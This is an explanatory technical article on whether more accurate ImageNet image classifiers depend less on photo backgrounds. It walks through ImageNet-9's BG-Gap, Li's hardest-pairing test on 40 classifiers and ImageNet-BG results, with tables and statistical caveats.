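# Do More Accurate ImageNet Classifiers Depend Less on Image Backgrounds?

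## How the background gap is measured

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a photograph. The best-studied classifiers learn from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, including goldfish, dog breeds and types of vehicle. Their training is supervised, meaning that the program receives a photograph with its correct class, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers so that this class gets a higher probability next time. Researchers then measure ImageNet accuracy (or top-1 accuracy), the share of ImageNet's validation photographs for which the program ranks the correct class first. They use the validation photographs because the public release, for instance on Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* page, doesn't include labels for the separate test photographs.

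ImageNet accuracy has risen from under 60% to nearly 90% since 2012, but accuracy alone does not show where the improvement comes from. A classifier may identify a fish correctly because it has learned what fish look like, or partly because the photograph is full of water. To separate these two causes, *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a test that keeps the object the same while changing its background. Later work on backgrounds often reuses its images.

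### The classifiers

Most of the classifiers that matter here are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. AlexNet (2012) has eight layers and an ImageNet accuracy somewhat under 60%. VGG (2014) stacks up to 19 layers of very small filters and scores a little over 70%. ResNet (2015) added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, which made much deeper networks trainable; the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, scores about 76 to 78%. Wide ResNet (2016) puts more filters into each layer instead of adding layers, and scores about 78.5%. EfficientNet (2019) enlarges depth, width and image size together in fixed proportion, and its versions score from about 77% to about 84%. ConvNeXt (2022) is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022),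 which introduced ConvNeXt, reports 82.1% for a small version and 87.8% for the largest. Classifiers in current use cover about as wide a range. The 40 that Li (2026) drew from a public library for *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* have accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%.

Classifiers with the same architecture can differ in accuracy. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, trained a ResNet-50 to about 76.4% accuracy. The ResNet-50 in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* has 76.1%, and the one that Xiao and colleagues tested has 77.6%. The highest accuracies also depend on extra training data. The ConvNeXt with 87.8% was first trained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection of photographs. Comparing the weakest classifiers with the strongest therefore partly compares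 their training sets.

### Why a background predicts a label

Supervised training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the correct class, wherever it appears in the image. Photographs of fish contain water far more often than photographs of dogs do, so water is statistical evidence for "fish", and a network that uses it will make fewer errors on similar photographs.

People use backgrounds as evidence too. In *Noise or Signal*, the blog post accompanying their paper, Xiao and colleagues describe a half-hidden object under water, which most people would guess is a fish rather than a dog. But a person who can see that it is a dog will still call it a dog, while classifiers often get equivalent cases wrong. Li pasted the same 100 airplanes onto several kinds of background and tested 20 classifiers on them. Their average accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on clouds than on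 flat grey, and 51 points lower on buildings.

### Building ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues first sorted 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine groups: dog (116 classes), bird (52), vehicle (42), reptile (36), carnivore (35), insect (27), instrument (26), primate (20) and fish (16). They based the groups on WordNet, the English database from which ImageNet takes its labels. WordNet arranges nouns by kind, so that a flamingo falls under birds and a bird under animals. Xiao and colleagues chose nine broad nouns and grouped the ImageNet classes below each. The groups had to be coarse because too few ImageNet photographs have the annotations needed for the next step.

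That annotation is the bounding box, a rectangle around the object. The team kept only photographs with exactly one box. When they needed the object, they required more than half of the box to remain after the crop that comes before classification. When they needed the background, they dropped photographs whose box filled more than 90% of the picture, because blacking out the box would have left little of the picture visible.

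A box around a bird also contains a lot of sky, so the team still had to find the bird's outline. They used GrabCut, an algorithm from 2004 that starts from the box, estimates which colours belong to the object and which to its surroundings, and redraws the boundary over several rounds. Because GrabCut makes mistakes, the team checked the results by hand for the test images, though not for the training images. They threw out cut-outs that kept a significant part of the background or missed the object. They also threw out background-only images in which another member of the class was still visible, as happens when a photograph has two dogs but only one box. After they balanced the classes, 450 test images per class remained, 4,050 in all, along with 5,045 training images per class.

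Removing an object leaves a hole in the photograph. The team filled it by finding the largest horizontal or vertical strip outside the object's bounding box, repeating that strip until it covered the whole frame, and copying the result into the hole. A neural network could have filled the hole instead, but it might have learned that insects sit on flowers and could put an insect back where the team had removed one. All the backgrounds later placed behind new objects come from these tiled images.

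Original is the set of unedited photographs, and the team made seven edited versions of it:

| Version | Where the object was | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the object | its own |
| Only-BG-B | a black rectangle | its own |
| Only-BG-T | tiled background | its own |
| No-FG | a black silhouette | its own |
| Only-FG | the object | black |
| Mixed-Same | the object | from another image of the same class |
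| Mixed-Rand | the object | from an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | the object | from an image of the next class in a fixed order |

Some of the versions separate objects from backgrounds less completely than their names suggest. No-FG removes the object but keeps its shape. Only-FG puts the object on black, which is still a background, though an uninformative one. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) also uses white and random noise for this kind of control. If Mixed-Rand draws backgrounds evenly from the nine classes, about one image in nine gets a background from its own class by chance. No image in Mixed-Next does, which makes it the harder test. A ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes got 75.6% on Mixed-Rand and 71.2% on Mixed-Next.

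That network was trained on IN-9L, a training set about four times as large as ImageNet-9's own. IN-9L includes the ImageNet photographs of the 370 classes whether or not they have a bounding box. Networks trained on it classify images into only the nine coarse classes, so their results should not be compared directly with those of networks trained on all of ImageNet. This complicates comparisons with the oldest architectures, AlexNet and VGG, which appear in the 2020 results table only in versions trained on IN-9L. EfficientNet appears only in a version trained on all of ImageNet. Only ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet appear in both versions.

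### Scoring a 1,000-class network on nine classes

A network trained on all of ImageNet gives a probability to each of 1,000 classes. None of these classes is "bird", so the experimenter needs a rule that turns the probabilities into one of nine answers.

The simplest rule takes the class with the highest probability and looks up its group. If the photograph shows a toucan and the network ranks "flamingo" first, the answer counts as correct because both belong to "bird" (an example from *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, 2024). Another rule adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the group with the largest total. *DECAF* (You, 2026) summed probabilities this way for 24 ImageNet networks, and Li did the same with eight groups of animals and vehicles.

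The two rules can disagree. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.3 to "seashore", which lies outside all nine groups, and 0.2 to each of three kinds of fish. Looking up the group of the top class yields an error, while adding up the probabilities within each group yields "fish" with a total of 0.6. A misleading background could plausibly push "seashore" to the top in this way. Xiao and colleagues do not state their rule in the paper, so a small difference between their figures and someone else's may come from the rule rather than the networks.

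Under either rule, the nine-class task is far easier than ImageNet. ResNet-50 gets 77.6% on ImageNet and 96.2% on Original, because mistaking one kind of bird for another no longer counts as an error. Random guessing among the nine classes would give 11.1%.

### The BG-Gap and the pasting loss

Xiao and colleagues decided against measuring background dependence by the fall in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand, because those two versions differ in more than the class of the background. GrabCut leaves rough edges around the object, which ordinary photographs do not have, and traces of the old background, such as a fringe of grass around a dog's legs. The edges might lower a classifier's accuracy and the traces might raise it, whatever the new background was.

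Mixed-Same has the same defects, but its new backgrounds come from the right class. The team therefore took Mixed-Same as the reference and defined

BG-Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand,

in percentage points. What the classifier loses before that, although the new background still suits the class, is the pasting loss:

pasting loss = accuracy on Original − accuracy on Mixed-Same.

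The drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Same and the drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand add up to the total drop from Original to Mixed-Rand. Comparing Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand works best image by image. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs a Mixed-Same image with a Mixed-Rand image only if both show the same cut-out in the same place, so only the background differs within a pair.

MobileNet-v3, a small network designed for phones, has an ImageNet accuracy of 67.9%. In the results of Xiao and colleagues, it gets 91.0% on Original, 69.7% on Mixed-Same and 56.1% on Mixed-Rand. The total drop of 34.9 points consists of a pasting loss of 21.3 points and a BG-Gap of 13.6 points. Out of 4,050 images, the network classifies about 860 fewer correctly when the objects are on other backgrounds of their own class, and about 550 fewer again when the class of the background is random. These are net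 counts, since the network will also have classified some images correctly that it got wrong before.

The BG-Gap is therefore well under half of the total fall, yet writers often call either number "the gap". A network could also cut its total fall by a third just by handling pasted images better, with no change in its BG-Gap. Other benchmarks measure drops from different starting points. *ImageNet-E* (2023), which edits ImageNet photographs, reports an "accuracy drop" of 13.34% under changed backgrounds and of up to 35.52% with busy textures such as leopard skin. These figures are close to MobileNet-v3's two numbers only by coincidence. The "drop" in Li starts from random combinations of objects and backgrounds, so it is not a BG-Gap either.

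Some of the pasting loss comes from removing the object's own background rather than from cut-and-paste artifacts, so the loss probably shouldn't be ignored. Mixed-Same matches backgrounds only by coarse class, so a forest bird may end up in front of a lagoon made by repeating a strip of another photograph.

Li cut objects out of photographs from COCO, a collection with annotated outlines, and pasted each one back onto its own surroundings. For 18 of 20 classifiers, the number of correct answers changed by no more than 8 in 800. On a second set of photographs, this held for 14 of the 20. The result does not carry over directly to ImageNet-9, because COCO's outlines differ from GrabCut's and a net count can hide changes that cancel. But it suggests that careful pasting need not lower accuracy by anything like 21 points. If so, the BG-Gap understates how much a classifier depends on backgrounds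 overall. It measures the part that comes from the background's coarse class, which Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand can isolate.

With 4,050 test images, the BG-Gap of a network like MobileNet-v3 has a standard error of about one percentage point if we treat the two accuracies as independent. It is probably smaller in practice, because both versions of the images show the same objects. A one-point difference between two classifiers' gaps is weak evidence on its own. The same gap can also mean different things at different accuracy levels, because differences shrink as accuracies approach 100%, so some analyses use log-odds instead.

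The relationship between BG-Gap and ImageNet accuracy across many classifiers can be interpreted in three ways. First, more accurate classifiers may depend less on backgrounds, in which case further progress would bring the gap towards zero. Second, some gap may remain at every accuracy, in which case ordinary supervised training may reduce the dependence on backgrounds but does not remove it. Third, the gap may shrink only because more accurate classifiers make fewer errors of every kind, including those caused by changed backgrounds, and not because they depend less on backgrounds in particular.

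## The case that the gap closes as classifiers improve

The idea that more accurate classifiers tend to depend less on backgrounds goes back to the paper that introduced ImageNet-9. Xiao and colleagues made the claim in the abstract of their 2020 preprint and kept it when they published the paper at the ICLR conference in 2021.

### Five networks in 2020

The numbers supporting the claim come from networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Xiao and colleagues tested these networks on ImageNet-9 without training them on its nine coarse classes. Their results table includes five such networks. All figures below are percentages, except the last two columns, which are percentage points.

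| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Pasting loss | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9 | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2 | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | 80.0 | 96.8 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

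DPN-92, a convolutional network from 2017, is the most accurate of the five on ImageNet. Its BG-Gap is 43% smaller than that of MobileNet-v3, the least accurate, and its pasting loss is smaller by about the same proportion.

The team also plotted each pretrained network's accuracy on several ImageNet-9 tests against its ImageNet accuracy, and fitted a line to the points for each test. All the lines rise, but the Mixed-Rand line rises more steeply than the Mixed-Same line. The vertical distance between these two lines is the BG-Gap at a given ImageNet accuracy, so the gap narrows as ImageNet accuracy increases. The table shows the same pattern, with accuracy rising from MobileNet-v3 to DPN-92 by 15.7 points on Mixed-Same and by 21.5 points on Mixed-Rand, which shrinks the BG-Gap by 5.8 points.

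Xiao and colleagues wrote that this gap "trends towards closing", and said the same of the gaps between Mixed-Next and the other two tests. The Mixed-Next results are useful support because no image in that test gets a suitable background by chance.

The phrase means that the gap shrinks, not necessarily that it will reach zero. A straight line fitted to the five BG-Gaps in the table falls by about half a point for each point of ImageNet accuracy and would reach zero at about 96% accuracy. Five networks are too few to justify extrapolating that far. Even if the line held, a classifier with 89% accuracy would still have a gap of about 3 points.

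The plot names only two of its networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v3. Its horizontal axis runs from 55% to 90%, so it may contain networks that the table above leaves out. AlexNet, at just under 60%, would seem to belong at the left end. The results include an AlexNet with a BG-Gap of 22.0 points, which would make the table's trend look much steeper, but it can't be added to that pretrained series because it was trained on nine coarse classes from IN-9L. Such training goes with larger gaps, as with ResNet-50, which has a gap of 14.3 points when trained on IN-9L and 6.0 points when trained on all of ImageNet.

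### How much of the trend could be chance

The test has 4,050 images, and another 4,050 would have given slightly different gaps. If we treat the two accuracies p₁ and p₂ as independent, the standard error of their difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 4,050].

This gives a standard error of 0.9 points for DPN-92 and 1.1 points for MobileNet-v3. The gaps of these two networks, 7.8 and 13.6 points, differ by 5.8 points. The standard error of that difference combines the errors of both networks and is about 1.4 points. The difference is more than four times as large, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. The gaps of Wide-ResNet-50x2 and DPN-92 differ by 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference, so we can't tell from it which of the two depends less on backgrounds. The difference between ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet-50x2 is borderline, at 2.7 points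 with a standard error of 1.3.

These standard errors are probably too large, because the images share their objects, but they also leave out a more serious uncertainty, the choice of networks. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 differ by only 0.4 points in ImageNet accuracy, yet their BG-Gaps differ by 5.9 points, far more than sampling error would produce. So something other than accuracy affects the gap substantially, and with five networks it could produce a trend by chance. The rank correlation between accuracy and gap, which compares only how the networks rank on each measure and runs from −1 to 1, is −0.7. If the order of the five gaps were random, a value at least this negative would occur about one time in nine.

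The 2020 table therefore shows that some accurate networks have much smaller gaps than a weak one. It is only suggestive evidence that the gap generally falls as accuracy rises.

### Why accuracy might reduce the gap

Rising ImageNet accuracy could plausibly make networks rely less on backgrounds and more on objects, without anyone intending it. A lawn in the background is evidence for a dog, but it does little to show which of ImageNet's 116 dog classes is pictured. A network that already recognises dogs as dogs can improve on them only by telling the breeds apart, which requires using features of the animal itself. Progress on ImageNet may consist largely of such improvements.

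Xiao and colleagues tested a version of this idea to explain why the pretrained networks had such small gaps. They took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups, 144 in all, and trained networks on the same photographs with finer or coarser labels. The BG-Gap was 13.3 points with all 144 labels, 2.3 points smaller than with nine. The effect is in the expected direction, but it accounts for only a small part of the difference between these networks and a pretrained ResNet-50, which had a gap of 6.0 points.

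They then varied the number of training photographs, from a quarter of ImageNet-9's own training set to four times its size. Accuracy rose on all the tests as the training set grew, while the BG-Gap stayed almost the same. This result counts against the claim that the gap closes as accuracy rises. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that these networks learned from a small part of ImageNet, and that the field's progress came from better architectures and training methods as well as from more photographs. But that reply narrows the claim, because it concedes that some ways of raising accuracy may reduce the gap and others may not.

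The test itself doesn't seem to prevent the gap from closing. A network trained on Mixed-Rand images, in which the background carries no information about the label, had nearly identical accuracies on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, though it was less accurate on Original than a network trained in the ordinary way. Ordinary supervised training offers no such incentive to ignore the background, but the result shows that a network can have a gap near zero and still recognise pasted objects.

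### Forty classifiers on COCO objects

Li provided much better evidence for the trend in November 2026. Li tested 40 classifiers with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%, each from a different family of architectures, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids of the two. The test uses COCO photographs, so the images are new as well.

Li took 100 objects of each of eight kinds (cars, buses, dogs, trucks, cats, airplanes, horses and trains) and 100 backgrounds of each of eight kinds (sky, trees, concrete walls, grass, snow, sea, buildings and clouds). Each background was a square crop from a photograph, with one material filling at least 90% of the crop and no annotated object in it. Li placed every object at the same size on one background of each kind, which made 6,400 composites.

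Li then looked for a particularly misleading way to pair objects with backgrounds. Each of the eight kinds of object gets a different one of the eight kinds of background, so there are 40,320 possible pairings. To avoid choosing a pairing and testing it on the same classifiers, Li split the 40 classifiers into a choosing half and a held-out half. Li sorted them by ImageNet accuracy, took them two at a time, and tossed a coin to decide which of the two went into which half. The classifiers in the choosing half did worst with cars on clouds, buses on concrete walls, dogs on sky, trucks on sea, cats on grass, airplanes on buildings, horses on snow and trains on trees.

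For the held-out half, the quantity of interest is

drop = mean accuracy over 200 random pairings − accuracy on the hardest pairing.

The random pairings contain the same objects and backgrounds as the hardest ones, in equal numbers, so only the combinations differ. As a control, pasting the objects back onto their own backgrounds barely changed the number of correct answers from 18 held-out classifiers on the first set of photographs. Those classifiers, the only ones counted here, had a mean accuracy of 49.8% on the random pairings and 42.4% on the hardest, a drop of 7.4 points.

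That figure overstates the drop, because the search tried 40,320 pairings on these same photographs, and the worst of so many will look worse than it really is. After allowing for the search, Li could put the lower bound of the drop at only 1.3 points, below the 3 points fixed in advance as the smallest drop worth counting. The main evidence is a second set of 1,600 photographs that were not used to choose the pairing. On these, 14 classifiers passed the pasting control, and their mean accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. On a third set, the drop was 7.1 points. Blurring the edges of the pasted objects, or trimming them by a pixel, made little difference, so rough outlines probably don't explain why the pairing is hard.

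### The drop and the BG-Gap

The drop and the BG-Gap can't be put on one scale, because the drop starts roughly where the BG-Gap ends, at random combinations of object and background, and measures the further loss from a bad combination. A classifier could in principle have a large BG-Gap and a small drop, if random backgrounds already caused most of the loss in accuracy.

Li also measured accuracy on the easiest pairing, the one on which the choosing half did best. The difference between the easiest and hardest pairings is more like the BG-Gap, because it compares helpful backgrounds with misleading ones. The table below gives both measures on the second set of photographs for the 14 held-out classifiers that passed the control. The differences between easiest and hardest were calculated from the accuracies in Li's appendix.

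| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Easiest pairing (%) | Hardest pairing (%) | Easiest minus hardest (points) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 67.6 | 44.1 | 23.2 | 20.9 | 8.5 |
| VGG-16 | 73.4 | 60.2 | 38.5 | 21.7 | 11.5 |
| MnasNet | 74.7 | 51.7 | 31.4 | 20.3 | 9.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.6 | 56.8 | 37.0 | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| LeViT-128S | 76.5 | 59.6 | 37.9 | 21.7 | 9.9 |
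| FBNetV3-D | 78.7 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Antialiased ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 54.2 | 41.9 | 12.3 | 7.0 |
| XCiT-S24 | 82.6 | 54.6 | 47.0 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| ReXNet-R | 82.6 | 63.6 | 47.7 | 15.9 | 7.7 |
| FocalNet-B | 83.8 | 57.4 | 51.5 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| CAFormer-S36 | 85.8 | 65.1 | 54.1 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| PP-HGNetV2-B6 | 86.2 | 64.9 | 55.1 | 9.8 | 4.5 |
| MaxxViT-V2 Base | 86.6 | 63.1 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
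| EVA Giant | 88.9 | 57.8 | 49.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 |

The mean drop is 9.2 points for the six classifiers below 80% and 4.6 points for the eight above it. Li reports a rank correlation between drop and ImageNet accuracy of −0.91 on the first set of photographs (18 classifiers) and −0.80 on the second (14 classifiers). Li chose this analysis after the results were in, which calls for some caution. But correlations this strong would be unlikely if the order were random, and comparing drop with accuracy is about the most obvious check to make.

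The six classifiers that the pasting control excluded on the second set of photographs have drops between 5.4 and 9.9 points, and again the weaker ones tend to have the larger drops. The control therefore did not produce the trend by excluding classifiers that contradicted it.

EVA Giant leads MobileNetV3-Small by 13.7 points on the easiest pairing and by 26.2 on the hardest, which suggests that helpful backgrounds hide much of the difference between a weak classifier and a strong one. Accordingly, ImageNet accuracy correlates more strongly with accuracy on the hardest pairing (0.93) than with accuracy on the easiest (0.66).

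### Objections to the newer evidence

A ceiling near 100% accuracy is unlikely to fully explain why strong classifiers have smaller drops. The accuracies here are well below 100%: EVA Giant goes from 57.8% on the easiest pairing to 49.4% on the hardest, and MobileNetV3-Small from 44.1% to 23.2%. Converting each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the drop is 0.96 for MobileNetV3-Small, still almost three times EVA Giant's 0.34. The accuracies are averages over eight kinds of object, and accuracy on dogs hardly changes with the background, so a ceiling may affect individual kinds.

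Extra training data is a more serious rival explanation. Five of the 20 held-out classifiers were trained on larger collections as well as on ImageNet, and four of those five are the four most accurate of the 20. As a group, the five have smaller drops than the other 15. On the second set of photographs, the drop measured against the average over all combinations is 4.6 points for the five and 7.2 points for the other 15. Perhaps the additional photographs reduce background dependence and accuracy has no effect.

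The trend exists without extra training data, at least up to an accuracy of about 84%. The documentation for 15 of the classifiers lists only ImageNet's 1,000-class training set, and their accuracies run from 67.6% to 83.8%. If we rank these 15 by the drops that Li gives for the second set of photographs, including those that failed the pasting control, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy is about −0.85. Their two smallest drops, FocalNet-B's 1.8 points and XCiT-S24's 3.2, are below the average for the five classifiers with more data. This trend is probably the best single piece of evidence that the gap shrinks as supervised classifiers improve.

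The smallest drop is a less convincing example of a closed gap than it looks, because the model may have learned from the photographs used to make the test. BEiT-3 Large, a vision transformer in the choosing half with an ImageNet accuracy of 87.5%, loses only 0.4 points on the second set of photographs, with an uncertainty interval from −3.0 to 3.7. Its listed training data include COCO, the source of all the objects and backgrounds in the test.

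Two objects account for most of the average drop on the second set of photographs. Airplanes lose 22.9 points on buildings and trucks lose 13.9 on the sea, and together they contribute 4.6 of the 6.6 points. When Li removed airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea from the test, the remaining pairing showed a drop of 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. The trend across classifiers could therefore be mostly a trend in how they handle airplanes and trucks, and 6.6 points is not a good estimate of the typical drop from a bad background.

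The airplanes at least fit the idea that backgrounds mislead by association. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs but 69% of its bus photographs, so a classifier choosing among eight kinds of object could reasonably take a building as evidence for a bus. Similarly, grass appears in 5% of the cat photographs and 49% of the horse photographs. The classifiers learned mainly from other photographs, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the associations they picked up.

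Another problem is that the hardest pairing was selected by its average difficulty for the choosing half. Weak classifiers react more strongly to backgrounds, so they have more influence on which pairing is hardest, even though the half contains weak and strong classifiers in equal proportions. A strong classifier may have different weaknesses. If EVA Giant did worse with another pairing, its drop on this one would understate how far a background can mislead it. Li compared 200 splits of the classifiers, including the original, and every choosing half yielded airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, which suggests that the result does not depend on a few classifiers. But every half mixed weak and strong classifiers, so the comparison can't show which pairing would be hardest for strong classifiers alone.

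The drop shrinks mostly over the lower and middle part of the accuracy range. Among the seven classifiers in the table with an accuracy of 82.6% or more, the rank correlation between accuracy and drop on the second set of photographs is close to zero. On the first set the drops kept shrinking, to 1.3 points for MaxxViT-V2 Base and 1.7 for EVA Giant, but EVA Giant's drop rose to 4.6 points on the second set. The interval around a single classifier's drop is about seven points wide, so either pattern could be real. All 20 held-out classifiers, including the most accurate, have a positive drop on the second set, although for a few of them the interval includes zero.

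## The case that some gap remains at every accuracy

In the 2020 series, no network more accurate than ResNet-50 has a smaller BG-Gap. This may mean that networks stop making their crudest background errors while their accuracy is still low, and that the gap then levels off above zero.

A gap in every network tested so far doesn't establish that one remains at every accuracy. A classifier with 85% ImageNet accuracy and a 5-point gap fits a line that reaches zero at 96% about as well as it fits a permanent gap. Better evidence would be a gap that stops shrinking while accuracy keeps rising, or a reason to think that part of it can't go away.

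### ImageNet-9 scores above 80%

Few BG-Gaps have been published for supervised classifiers in this range. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) gives two, for BiT-m r101x3 and ViT L-16. BiT-m r101x3 is a scaled-up ResNet with 388 million parameters, about 15 times as many as a ResNet-50. ViT L-16 is a vision transformer with 305 million. Both were trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection, before training on ImageNet itself. Paul and Chen took the ImageNet accuracies of both networks, and all the scores for ResNet-50, from earlier publications. The last two columns below are in percentage points and the other numbers are percentages.

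| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Extra training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Pasting loss | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76 to 78 | no | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| BiT-m r101x3 | 84.7 | ImageNet-21k | 94.3 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| ViT L-16 | 85.2 | ImageNet-21k | 96.7 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Both large networks have a gap well above zero. Even BiT's gap of 4.6 points is about five standard errors above zero, if we treat the two accuracies as independent.

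The gaps Paul and Chen measured for BiT and ViT L-16 give no sign that progress has slowed. A straight line through the five gaps from 2020 predicts 5.5 points for BiT and 5.2 for ViT L-16, not far from the measured values. A constant gap of about 7 points from ResNet-50 upwards would fit nearly as well. Across these two large networks and the three best from 2020, the rank correlation between accuracy and gap is only −0.2, and five networks are too few to distinguish a slow decline from none.

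BiT's small gap is also less impressive than it looks, because so much of its loss is pasting loss, which the gap doesn't count. BiT gets fewer images right than ResNet-50 on both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, and its accuracy falls more from Original to Mixed-Rand, by 17.7 points against 16.7. It also does worse than ResNet-50 at sorting ordinary photographs into nine groups, which a network with 84.7% on ImageNet should not do, so perhaps the image size or preprocessing didn't suit it.

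Comparing results across papers adds another uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues reported a Mixed-Same accuracy of 82.3% for ResNet-50 in their 2020 preprint, 3.9 points below the figure that Paul and Chen quote. The two papers' BG-Gaps for ResNet-50 differ by 1.3 points, more than half the difference in BG-Gap between BiT and ViT L-16.

A study by You tested 24 ready-made networks on ImageNet-9, including EfficientNets, ConvNeXts and several kinds of transformer. It examined how a network's response develops as an image and its altered version gradually come into view. It did not report Mixed-Same or Mixed-Rand accuracies for the individual networks, which could have supplied much of the missing evidence. For EfficientNet and ConvNeXt above 80% accuracy, the useful evidence comes from other tests.

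### ImageNet-BG

In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) tested 13 networks from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-L. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs using ImageNet-S, which marks the pixels that belong to the object, and pasted them onto real and abstract backgrounds. The backgrounds they call real are scenes from the SUN397 collection and photographs of textures. The abstract ones are white, black or random noise. The full set has 434,121 images, including the unaltered photographs.

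This treatment degrades some objects more than others, so Piekarek and Szyc added human ratings of each class, from "bad" to "very good", which take into account the detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness of the cut-outs. The table below gives the fall in accuracy on real backgrounds for all classes, and accuracies for only the classes rated "very good". The last column was calculated from the two before it.

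| Network | Unaltered, all classes (%) | Fall on real, all classes (points) | Unaltered, very good (%) | Abstract, very good (%) | Real, very good (%) | Abstract minus real, very good (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1 | 25.4 | 61.5 | 47.1 | 39.1 | 8.0 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 74.5 | 16.8 | 77.9 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 5.6 |
| MobileNet V3 | 75.8 | 24.3 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 60.5 | 10.8 |
| VGG-19 | 76.3 | 16.1 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 68.4 | 5.1 |
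| RegNetY 800MF | 78.5 | 19.3 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 67.8 | 6.9 |
| Inception V3 | 79.0 | 15.3 | 82.5 | 75.6 | 71.6 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6 | 14.2 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 75.2 | 3.1 |
| ViT-L | 81.8 | 18.0 | 85.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 6.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 82.8 | 14.4 | 86.3 | 81.7 | 77.1 | 4.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 83.6 | 12.9 | 86.3 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 3.5 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 84.3 | 12.0 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 3.3 |
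| MaxViT-T | 84.5 | 11.7 | 87.5 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 3.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 9.5 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 3.4 |

Even the most robust model, ConvNeXt-L, loses accuracy on real backgrounds. Piekarek and Szyc report a 6.4% decline in their abstract. That matches the average of its losses on the classes rated "good" or "very good", which are 6.1, 6.1 and 7.0 points for three ways of choosing the backgrounds. It loses 9.5 points over all classes and 4.9 on the "very good" ones alone.

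The trend in the table mostly favours the view that the gap closes. The rank correlation between accuracy on the unaltered photographs and the fall on real backgrounds is −0.89, and the fall is still shrinking quickly among the best networks, from 14.4 points for EfficientNet-B3 to 9.5 for ConvNeXt-L. A straight line fitted to all 13 networks still gives a fall of about 5 points at 100% accuracy, but without AlexNet the line is steeper and reaches zero at about 99%. The extrapolation is weak evidence for either view because it depends so heavily on this one network from 2012.

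These falls start from the unaltered photograph, though, so they include a pasting loss and are not BG-Gaps. Subtracting accuracy on real backgrounds from accuracy on abstract ones removes much of that loss, because both use the same cut-out on a background that isn't its own. The difference is roughly how much more accuracy falls when the new background shows something rather than nothing.

This remainder does level off. On the "very good" classes it is 3.1 points for ResNet-152 and between 3.2 and 3.5 for SwinV2-B, EfficientNetV2-M, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-L, all of which are more accurate. No network more accurate than ResNet-152 has a smaller remainder, either on these classes or over all classes. Using log-odds to correct for the compression of differences near 100% does not reveal an improvement either, since ConvNeXt-L's difference is 0.25 and ResNet-152's is 0.17. Much of the recent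 progress on ImageNet-BG therefore seems to come from better handling of isolated objects, while the additional harm from a real scene or texture has hardly changed. This is probably the best evidence that part of the gap persists, although it rests on one ResNet that does unusually well for its accuracy.

The remainder is also an imperfect measure of background dependence. A SUN397 scene can contain objects from ImageNet classes, and ImageNet also has classes for scenery, such as "seashore" and "valley". If a network labels a teapot on a beach "seashore", that counts as an error, though the label describes the picture. Better recognition would not necessarily remove such errors, and might produce a few more. So a floor of about 3 points could come partly from test images that have two defensible answers.

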